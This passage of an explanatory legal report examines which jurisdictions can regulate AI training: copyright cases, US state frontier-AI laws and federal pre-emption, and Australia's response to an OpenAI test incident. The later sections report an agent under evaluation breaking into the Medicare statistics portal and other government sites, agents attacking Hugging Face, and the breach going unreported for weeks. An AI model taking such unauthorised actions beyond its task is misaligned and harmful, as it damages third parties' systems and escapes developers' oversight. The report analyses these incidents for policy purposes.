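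The court held a hearing on 10 March 2026. On 3 November, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises its judges, recommended in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that the court leave the training questions unanswered. Nothing in the case suggests that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he does not regard training as an "online use", the only kind the press publishers' right covers. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, had already called the reference "factually murky".

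Szpunar nevertheless discusses training at length, including whether EU copyright law can protect works against training outside the Union. He warns that his views on these hypothetical matters are sometimes provisional. If the court follows his advice, it will not settle the question of foreign training in this case. He thinks the exception generally permits training on protected works if the developer had lawful access to them and the owner has not reserved its rights, although Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) notes that Szpunar allows for exceptional cases.

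Szpunar sees fewer obstacles to applying EU law to the chatbot's answers, and considers this compatible with the territorial principle. An answer may infringe if the chatbot got round a paywall to reach the article, or if it recognisably repeats so much of the wording that the user no longer needs the original. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*, the provider is liable if such use is part of its business model or if it has not taken credible measures to prevent it. Curry's *EU Court Adviser Outlines Copyright Risks for Google Gemini* reports Szpunar's preliminary view that the dolphin summary itself probably did not infringe.

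The opinion is not binding, but the court's judges follow their advisers in most cases. Landauro and Foo (2026), in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*, expected a ruling in the coming months.

The developer held the evidence about training, so Like Company had the same difficulty as Getty. Angela Mills Wade, director of the European Publishers Council, asks in its *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism's Expense* (2026) how publishers can enforce their rights without knowing whether and how a developer used their work. Disclosure of the training data would help, but a copyright owner who sues over training must also find out where the computers were.

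### Does territorial copyright let developers choose their law?

These cases support the argument that a strictly territorial rule lets a developer choose which copyright law governs a training run. Copyright is territorial, and the copying happens where the computers are, which the developer can choose.

Copyright is territorial, so a photographer owns a separate right in each country, covering acts in that country. According to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025), the copyright rules of the country where a model is trained govern the training, even if the developer later releases the model in Europe. Territoriality limits which law applies more than which court may hear a case. In *Lucasfilm v Ainsworth* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that English courts can hear a claim against a defendant in England for infringing a foreign copyright. Getty might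 therefore have been able to sue Stability in London under the law of the place of training, but that country's copyright exceptions would also have applied.

Copying mostly happens where the training computers are, but some smaller acts of copying happen elsewhere. Hany Farid, an expert witness in London, explained that developers typically keep the training data on a desktop or laptop during early development. An engineer in London who tests code on 10,000 photographs copies them in the United Kingdom, even if the full training run happens in Oregon. The copyright owner could sue over those copies, but winning would not make the copying in Oregon unlawful.

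Developers have some choice about where to train a model. An English company could let researchers from German universities train one on computers in a third country. Power, cost and access to chips limit the options and often matter more than copyright. Smith did not find that Stability had chosen its cluster to avoid UK law. But a developer that cares about copyright can compare countries. Japan and Singapore broadly permit copying for computational analysis, while at the time of the Getty judgment the UK exception covered only non-commercial research.

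In TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, copyright scholar Andrés Guadamuz finds it ironic that stricter British law keeps training out of the country, where British copyright claims can't reach it. He suggests that looser exceptions could bring training back within reach. But copyright owners might gain little, because an exception generous enough to attract developers would also permit much of the copying that owners want to sue over.

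The argument therefore succeeds for the copies made during training, but it does not exempt developers from the law altogether. Getty has also sued Stability in the United States, and The New York Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft there over training. The government of a host state may, however, side with the developers. Curry reports that in September 2026 the US Justice Department supported OpenAI and Microsoft, arguing that limits on training could help foreign rivals.

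A developer has less control over the place of other acts that copyright law may cover.

| Act | Where it happens | What the developer can control |
|---|---|---|
| Copying works during training | At the data centre | The choice of data centre |
| Storing a memorised work in the model | On every computer that holds the model | Its own servers, but not the computers of people who download the model |
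| Reproducing a work in an answer | At least partly where the user receives it | Which countries it serves and what it filters |

### Three ways to limit that choice

One option is for courts to treat the model as a copy, as the Munich court did. This works for songs that a model can reproduce, but most works in the training data leave no retrievable copy. Developers can also reduce memorisation by removing duplicates before training.

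If Getty won on appeal, the import rule could cover even a model that contains no copies. But a company can offer a model without importing it. Stability let British users run some versions of Stable Diffusion on computers outside the United Kingdom, so only their prompts and the finished pictures crossed the border. If downloads became risky, developers could withdraw them and offer only remote use.

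Legislators could close that gap by regulating sales. The British Parliament could, for instance, ban commercial offers of a model, including for remote use, if training it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Such a rule would penalise a Japanese developer for copying that was lawful in Japan. Recital 106 of the EU AI Act has a similar aim, but the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais thinks it adds more confusion than clarity, according to MLex.

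Liability for outputs fits the territorial principle better than liability for training, because a developer cannot move its users. In London, Getty partly won its trade mark claim over watermarks. That claim depended on activity in the United Kingdom rather than on where the model was trained. Rosati (2026) suggests in *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* that a test based on where people can access a work online could also make it easier to enforce copyright against models trained outside the EU.

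But a developer can often avoid liability for outputs without changing how it trains. Getty dropped its copyright claim over generated pictures after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them. Stability had still trained on Getty's photographs, and Getty received no licence fee for that use. Output liability protects owners against a chatbot that replaces their articles or songs, but it does not get them paid for training that produces no recognisable copy.

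### What the courts could order

None of these cases gave a court the power to supervise a training run abroad. The courts became involved only after the models were in use, and could decide only the claims the parties brought. Getty sued five months after the first public release of Stable Diffusion. By December 2025, when Smith finalized the terms of her order, Stability had retired every version in dispute.

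An English court can order an English company to do something abroad and punish it at home if it refuses, so distance by itself did not prevent the judge from giving orders about training. But such an order must protect a legal right, and UK copyright gave Getty no right over copying in another country.

The Munich court could forbid OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics in Germany. OpenAI might comply by buying a licence, filtering answers or training a new model without the songs, so the judgment may influence a later training run abroad, but the court would have no control over that run. The Court of Justice has even less direct power in *Like Company*, because it interprets EU law and returns the case to the Hungarian court, which decides the facts and any remedy.

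Litigation can force a developer to disclose how it trained a model, but only as far as the dispute requires. Once Getty dropped its claim about training, Smith had no reason to establish where the cluster was. Copyright also protects authors and publishers, not the public. Szpunar observes that intellectual property law can address only a small fraction of AI's consequences. A developer that had licensed every work in its training data could train a dangerous model without giving any of these courts a reason to intervene.

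## US states, the federal government and training outside a state's borders

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws to address the danger that a frontier model could help cause mass death or damage. Each state regulates developers even if their data centres are in another state, such as Texas. Critics object that the states are regulating conduct outside their territory, as China did about the American rule on rented chips. But the states belong to a federation, so Congress can write one rule for all of them, and the Supreme Court can decide whether a state has exceeded its powers.

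### What the three laws require

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. The hypothetical developer in Johor would need about 146 days on the same chips to reach California's threshold, so its three-month run would fall outside SB 53 unless later fine-tuning added enough operations to exceed it.

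The heaviest duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape from control.

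California's SB 53 requires the developers it covers to publish summaries of their risk assessments before releasing a model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. SB 53 therefore covers some models that nobody outside the company can use, whereas the EU AI Act excludes testing and development before a model reaches the market. SB 53 doesn't prescribe a training method and lets developers choose their own safeguards, but the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow them.

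New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and aligned the Act closely with California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois followed in July with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). It goes further than the New York and California laws by requiring an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

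| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Stated link to the US state | None | As first passed, a model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | For the filing duty, developing, deploying or operating a model at least partly in Illinois |

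### Whether the place of training matters

No clause in SB 53 requires a developer to have a connection to California. Read literally, it would cover a Chinese company that trains in Johor and has never had a customer in California. Texas drafted its AI law more carefully. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) reports that the law applies to companies that do business in Texas, make a product or service that Texan consumers use, or develop or deploy an AI system there.

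A court would probably not read SB 53 so literally. American courts can hear a case against a company only if it has sufficient contacts with the state concerned, and California courts generally presume that their legislature did not mean to regulate events outside the state. Neither point would help OpenAI or Anthropic much, since both are headquartered in San Francisco.

Illinois requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts, and to pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in Illinois without this filing, with a penalty of 1,000 dollars a day. A company that trains only in Texas but offers its model to users in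 Chicago therefore has to file. Training in Illinois would also create the duty, but if it were the only trigger, a developer could avoid filing by training elsewhere, as it can avoid territorial copyright law.

### Frazier's argument

Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI law at the University of Texas, believes that the Constitution reserves the regulation of frontier training to the federal government. Frazier, in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, relies on three main premises:

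1. A developer cannot divide a frontier training run by jurisdiction.
2. A US state's rule about training therefore changes the model that the whole country receives.
3. The Constitution forbids one US state to govern people in the others.

The first premise is that training a separate model for each state is impractical. Frazier calls training even two frontier models, one for the San Francisco Bay Area and one for everybody else, a billion-dollar undertaking, and says developers cannot afford 50 runs that each last several months. A developer that obeys California's rules will therefore either offer Texans the same model it trained for Californians or withhold the model from everyone until it can comply.

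Frazier supports the third premise by appealing to the equality of the US states. He argues that California's population and economy give it no more authority over Texans than Delaware has, and that Texans cannot vote out California's legislators. He also denies that a US state gains power when Congress fails to act. He concludes that only the federal government should regulate how companies develop frontier models, while each US state may regulate how people use them within its borders.

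In The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, Frazier acknowledges a weak point in this argument, which is that scholars and courts disagree about which part of the Constitution contains the ban on extraterritorial laws. He names four candidates. Lawyers have argued most about one of them, the dormant Commerce Clause.

### The dormant Commerce Clause and the pork case

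The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the US states. The Supreme Court has long inferred that this also limits what a US state may do when Congress has passed no law, a limit known as the dormant Commerce Clause. It mainly bars protectionism, such as a tax on wine from other US states that spares local wine. Under a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), courts can also strike down a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

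Some older cases seemed to support a third rule, which barred any state law whose practical effect was to control commerce outside the state. Pork producers relied on it in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Californians get nearly all their pork from other US states, so farmers outside California bore most of the cost of larger pens.

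All nine justices refused to adopt a near-automatic ban on state laws with effects outside the state. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the court that the older cases had concerned discrimination against outsiders, and that many ordinary laws affect behaviour elsewhere. Companies that choose to sell in a US state must normally obey its laws. The decision removed the most direct legal support for Frazier's third premise.

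But the producers lost their second claim, under the balancing test, by only five votes to four. Six justices kept that test available for laws like California's. Five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce, but one of them, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, voted against the producers because she thought a court could not weigh economic costs against a moral objection to cruelty.

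Frazier replies that building new pig pens is feasible, whereas training a second frontier model may not be. The distinction is reasonable, but it helps him only under the balancing test, where it could show that the burden is heavy. A court would still have to weigh that burden against the benefit. Protecting Californians from a cyberattack or an engineered disease is a more familiar public purpose than protecting pigs in Iowa, so Barrett's difficulty might not arise.

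Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that laws like California's might raise questions under other clauses, including the Full Faith and Credit Clause, which requires each US state to respect the others' laws and judgments. Frazier's list includes those clauses. One justice's suggestion isn't binding precedent, so a developer that relied on it would be asking the courts to make new law.

### Do the three laws change how anyone trains?

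Frazier's second premise applies to rules that dictate how models are trained. Suppose California required developers to remove detailed virology papers from their training data, while Texas forbade them to leave out lawful scientific work. No single model could comply with both laws, and Frazier's case for one national rule would be very strong.

The three laws in force or about to take effect do not conflict in this way. A developer can publish one safety framework and send it to all three states. Where the laws differ, it can follow the strictest requirement, by reporting incidents within 72 hours everywhere and hiring the auditor that Illinois requires. SB 53 and the Illinois bill accept the report that developers already publish with a new model, if it contains the required information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as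 "substantially harmonized" and, in effect, a national standard.

Levi and colleagues, who also advise companies, see an "emerging patchwork" instead. Both descriptions are fair. The common process covers most of the work, but the developer still has to track different dates, forms and officials, and a fourth US state could add a duty that doesn't fit that process.

Frazier might answer that a framework can change training indirectly. A developer that faces a penalty for breaking its promise to test for bioweapon knowledge may retrain a model that fails the test. However, the developer wrote the promise and can revise it if it publishes its reasons. Frazier's argument better fits an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on companies that supply computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in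 2024, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains the shutdown duty.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The institute generally favours light regulation, so its support suggests that opponents of state rules on training do not necessarily oppose transparency laws.

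A second reply to Frazier, which follows from *Ross*, is that California regulates companies that do business there, and they could leave. This is less persuasive when applied to the public, because if a developer stays and changes its only model, Texans get the changed model without having made any choice. People outside Europe are in the same position when companies apply European rules worldwide (the Brussels effect). But a lack of rules also affects people who had no vote. If an unsafe model from Texas attacked a hospital in Chicago, the patients would have had no more influence on the Texas legislature than Texans have on California's.

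### Federal attempts to displace the laws

Under Article VI of the Constitution, federal statutes override conflicting state law, which is called pre-emption. Congress can therefore end the dispute by passing a law. A president can't do so by order alone, and a federal agency can do so only within the powers Congress has given it.

Congress has so far declined to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump's Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, then created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

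The order did not itself repeal any state laws. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued within days that a president has no authority to eliminate them. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which existing federal law would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC also disputes that the FTC has the power to override state laws.

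The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's Act, which covered automated decisions about people, not frontier training. Colorado replaced the Act with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court ruled. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it was still unclear at the end of November whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a ruling before Congress passed a statute. The courts have therefore not tested Frazier's argument on the laws it was meant for.

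In Utah, federal pressure worked without court action. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the state's lower house. The bill had passed a committee without dissent but died in the senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. Fiefia won a state senate seat in November and plans to bring the bill back. Elsewhere the pressure had less effect. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that US states were legislating more six months after the president's warning.

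Attention in Congress shifted to a bargain in which a federal safety law would replace state ones. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) published a draft in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and it would have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. This is close to the line Frazier draws between development and use.

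The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, and would stop US states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

In the November 2026 midterm elections, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, and they take control of both chambers in January. After the elections, on 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would turn the ban into "floor preemption", which leaves a state law in place if it protects people more than the federal law does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had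 not agreed to the changes.

A federal floor would require someone to decide which law protects people more. If the federal deadline for reporting incidents were 72 hours, it would clearly replace California's 15-day deadline. If the federal law had weaker audit requirements than Illinois's law but better protection for whistleblowers, the answer would depend on whether a court compared individual provisions or whole laws.

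Industry wants federal rules to set a maximum as well as a minimum for state regulation. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told a panel on 1 December that the real question was whether the country had a harmonised approach. His association's economist estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about 600 billion dollars through 2035, but the figure rests on the association's own assumptions and concerns state AI laws in general. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia, on the same panel, opposed broad pre-emption but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state borders to the federal government. Fiefia, a leading defender of state laws, therefore partly agrees with Frazier about who should regulate frontier training, but not about what US states may do while Congress does nothing.

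The new majority cannot decide the matter alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. As of December 2026, therefore, no federal statute displaces the three laws, and the federal government has no comparable mandatory law. Its scheme for examining models before release, which an executive order set up in June, is voluntary.

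SB 53 and the Illinois bill both let a developer comply by following any federal standard that state officials designate as equivalent. In California, this applies at least to incident reporting. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

Even a strict version of the FRONTIER Act would leave states some power over development, because the bill preserves laws that apply to business generally. On 16 November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, used such laws to sue OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. He accuses the company of unfair or fraudulent business practices and of creating a public nuisance by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

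Bonta wants a San Francisco court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that he had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Because OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco, the court's power over the company does not depend on where the test servers were. If Bonta wins, a court order could affect how OpenAI develops its models more directly than SB 53 does.

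### What the federation has that countries lack

American institutions have not yet settled who may regulate frontier training, but they can do so without the losing side's consent. A developer that objects to SB 53 can sue the responsible California officials in federal court. The Justice Department can sue California itself, and one US state can ask the Supreme Court to hear a complaint against another. A defendant cannot stop any of these cases simply by refusing to take part. The International Court of Justice, by contrast, can decide a dispute between countries only if they have accepted its jurisdiction. China could protest against the American rule on rented chips, but it had no automatic right to bring the whole question of who may regulate training in Johor before a court.

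Congress can replace conflicting state rules with a single federal one, which judges in every state must apply. No legislature has that power over the United States, China and Malaysia. These countries could agree on a common rule by treaty, but each would have to accept it.

A US state that loses a dispute over who may regulate AI training must accept the result, because the Supreme Court held in *Texas v. White* (1869) that a state cannot leave the Union by its own decision. A country, by contrast, can refuse to join a treaty and can often withdraw from one. Developers can leave a jurisdiction more easily than states can. A company that moves its training from California to Texas is still subject to federal law and the federal courts. If it moves the training to Johor, Malaysia, Congress and the federal courts have power over it only through the company, its chips or its American customers.

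## OpenAI's agents and the Australian Medicare portal

Australia became an affected state on 18 June 2026, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on the country's universal health insurance. Australia's claim to jurisdiction depended on what the agent had done to this government system. It could not rely on the developer's nationality, because OpenAI is American, or on access to the Australian market, because OpenAI had not yet released the model.

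### A test of an unreleased model

OpenAI said its models were looking up answers to questions about Australia "during an internal evaluation", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. An evaluation measures what a model can do and leaves its parameters unchanged. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) calls the incident a training exercise, but OpenAI's account is more specific. The company found the incident in a review of both training and evaluation runs, which may explain why the two were confused.

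The agent was therefore being tested, so the case does not show harm from a training run. It bears directly only on tests that a developer runs before release, the stage that the EU AI Act largely leaves out. Public accounts do not identify the servers, so it is unclear which country the test ran in, though the United States is plausible.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, did not give it some of the data it requested, and the agent turned to the Medicare portal. There it obtained published and unpublished statistics, parts of internal program files and settings, and a list of files. It also left a small test file on the server. OpenAI and the government both said they had found no sign that it reached patient records. By October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed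 data in at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

### Who knew, and when

On 23 November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the sequence of events and places the breach early on 19 June, Australian time. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives the date when Services Australia, which runs Medicare, alerted the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency.

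| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains unauthorised access | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and alerts the Signals Directorate | 88 |
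| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |
| 24 September | The government's announcement reaches the public | 97 |

OpenAI attributed its delay of about a month to "validating and investigating the facts". It then wrote to a mailbox meant for tips from the public, which Services Australia checked once a day. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September and heard nothing about the breach. OpenAI later said that Altman did not know of the breach at the time, although others in the company did.

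### The hearing in Sydney

A parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI on 6 October. Altman declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who flew in from the United States and began with an apology (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, The Straits Times, 2026). Australia's parliament can summon witnesses and order them to produce documents, but it cannot force someone in California to attend.

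Kwon said that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted more facts before they told anyone. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that no Australian rule had required them to report such an incident, according to LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. Both said they would support a legal duty to report.

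The committee had to rely on OpenAI's word for much of this, because the records belonged to the company. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of them for similar incidents, using around 7,000 processors at a cost of more than 500,000 US dollars a day. It had already warned more than 100 organisations worldwide. Fortune (2026) describes an earlier case in which OpenAI's agents turned a German wiki site into a message board for tips on cheating in tests. Each country where one of the warned organisations operates could make the same kind of claim as Australia, but would depend on OpenAI for most of the evidence.

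OpenAI also promised an Australian taskforce on the risks of capable AI and offered credits to support government work. These were voluntary commitments. No published agreement gives Australian officials access to OpenAI's test systems or the right to stop a test.

### OpenAI's liability under Australian law

Australia has a strong claim to apply its own law to the breach, because the access took effect on an Australian government system. The modest harm counts against the claim under the effects principle. But many countries punish unauthorised access to a computer even when the intruder takes nothing valuable, and governments also have a security interest in their own systems. Neither point would justify requiring an Australian licence for every test in California, since most tests have no effect in Australia.

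Australia's federal Criminal Code covers computer offences committed abroad if the result occurs in Australia, so acting from overseas would not prevent a prosecution. Proving intent would be harder, because the basic offence of unauthorised access requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. The agent is not a legal person, and OpenAI says it learned of the breach only in August. Prosecutors would have to show that somebody at the company had that intent and knowledge in June, or attribute them to the company in some other way, for instance by showing that its corporate culture tolerated such conduct.

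The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That article also claims that the agent broke no current law, but the lack of a formal report doesn't establish that. The Associated Press is more careful, saying in ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) that it isn't clear whether the breach was illegal.

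The government asked several agencies for a rapid review, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations but kept the findings secret. One recommendation is that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if a company's model caused harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Prosecutors would no longer need to prove that anyone at the company knew about the intrusion. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024.

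Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke as saying nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Citing the Guardian, it also reports that OpenAI will face no criminal penalties over the Medicare breach.

### What the United States might owe Australia

OpenAI's liability is separate from any responsibility of the United States. Under international law, a private company's act counts as an act of its government only in certain cases, such as when the government directed or controlled the act. Nothing suggests that American officials directed this test. But a state also has its own duty to prevent people from using its territory to harm other states.

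In the Trail Smelter arbitration, the United States was the affected state. Sulphur dioxide from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, drifted south and damaged crops and trees in the state of Washington. The tribunal held in 1941 that a state may not use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It held Canada responsible even though the smelter was privately owned.

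The International Court of Justice stated the duty more generally in the *Corfu Channel* case in 1949. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The court could not establish who laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them. It held that Albania should have warned the ships, because a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights.

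Even if the test ran in America, an Australian claim against the United States would be weak on these authorities:

- **Harm:** The agent took aggregate statistics, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident minor as far as personal privacy was concerned. That is far from dead sailors, and probably below the serious injury that the Trail Smelter tribunal required.
- **Knowledge:** OpenAI itself did not notice the breach for 54 days, and there is no public evidence that American officials knew earlier. If they learned of it in August and said nothing, Australia could at least complain, as Britain did, that nobody had warned it.
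- **Care:** The duty requires reasonable efforts and does not guarantee a result. Australia would have to identify a precaution that the United States should have taken in June. It could point to the lack of any general American duty to report dangerous AI behaviour, but such a duty might not have prevented the breach.

The second of these arguments weakens with each further incident. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, American officials could no longer say that nobody had foreseen an agent leaving its test and entering outside systems. In the week before the Sydney hearing, OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about another unauthorised access there. A claimant would find it easier to show what Washington should have known if the claim concerned an incident that late.

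The two governments also disagree about whether the duty applies to computer networks. Australia said in 2017 that a state should take reasonable steps to end a wrongful act from its territory if it knows about the act and is able to end it. In a collection of national positions that the United Nations published in 2021, the United States said it had not found enough state practice to support such a general obligation. Albanese took his complaint to Altman, and Australia does not appear to have publicly accused the United States of breaching any duty.

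### Why the duty gives Australia no right to inspect

If Australia could prove that the United States had failed in its duty, it could demand that Washington stop the harm, pay compensation and prevent a repetition. It still could not send inspectors into an American data centre, for the reason given in the *Lotus* judgment.

*Corfu Channel* is direct authority for this. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel without Albania's consent, partly to secure the mines as evidence. The court held that this violated Albanian sovereignty, even though Albania had breached its own duty to warn ships about the mines. An Australian agency that entered OpenAI's servers to collect logs would have a similar problem, even if its suspicions proved correct.

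The Trail Smelter tribunal imposed limits on the smelter's emissions and required instruments to measure them. It could do so because, in a 1935 convention, Canada and the United States had asked it to decide what measures the smelter should adopt. A comparable arrangement for AI tests would need American consent.

Australian police can ask for American help under the two countries' treaty on criminal evidence, and American officials would then collect the records under American law. But these requests normally arise from a criminal investigation, and the federal police had not opened one.

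### Would a duty to report have changed the outcome?

A reporting rule would have shortened the delay but not prevented the breach. If OpenAI had been required to tell Australia within 72 hours of discovery, the deadline New York and Illinois have chosen, its report would have been due on 15 August, 26 days before it actually sent the email. A 15-day deadline like California's would have made the report due 14 days before the email. The agent had already taken the data in June, and under either deadline the vulnerability would still have stayed open for at least eight weeks.

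The American laws would have done little to help Australia. Only California's was in force at the time. Its reporting duty focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, and the reports go to California officials.

Most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed anything, so monitoring mattered more than the deadline. OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and an alarm sounds if one uses the internet in an unintended way, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Kwon credited this change for the warning to New South Wales, which arrived within 48 hours. A duty that starts only at discovery gives a developer no reason to improve its monitoring and might tempt it to monitor less.

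The report also has to reach someone who can act on it. No one at Services Australia opened the September email for almost 36 hours. A single government contact point, staffed at night, would have removed that delay at little cost and without requiring authority over a foreign company.

The rapid review asks the government to consider mandatory reporting within a fixed time, and to explore legal protection for companies that report promptly. The model for this protection is Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict how agencies may use what a company tells them about a cyberattack. It would encourage candour but could make a later prosecution harder.

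### From affected state to market state

Albanese also announced an AI safety regulator with the power to impose large penalties. The standards would apply to frontier developers that want to operate in Australia, and could require independent evaluation, rapid incident reports, and security controls at every stage of development and deployment. None of this was binding by early December. The recommendations created no reporting duty and set no starting date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). In September a junior minister hoped to introduce bills before the end of the year, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), but the government now plans to introduce them in 2027.

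Controls at every stage of development would cover training, which the Medicare incident did not involve. Australia could not easily justify such controls by the effects of one test. It would instead rely on its position as a market state, which would also give it means of enforcement that it lacked in June.

OpenAI has more at stake in Australia than its customers. It plans to be one of the first buyers of computing power at a new data centre in Eastern Creek, Sydney, which was still waiting for clearance in October. Once the centre opens, Australia will be the host state for whatever OpenAI runs in it, though not for tests in America.

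Australia also has reasons to be cautious with this power. The government wants American AI companies to invest, and it has already angered American technology firms by banning social media for children under 16 and refusing to relax copyright law for AI training. A condition on operating in Australia does not bind a developer that has no business there. Such a company's agent could enter the same portal from abroad, and Australia could then only apply its criminal law and ask the country where the agent ran for help.

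## Training spread over several countries or placed in orbit

The servers used in the Medicare test were in some country, though public accounts do not name it. A developer can also divide a training run among several countries, so that each hosts only part of it, or put the computers on satellites. Divided runs have produced working models, though these are far less capable than frontier models, and training in orbit has barely begun.

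### How distant sites train one model

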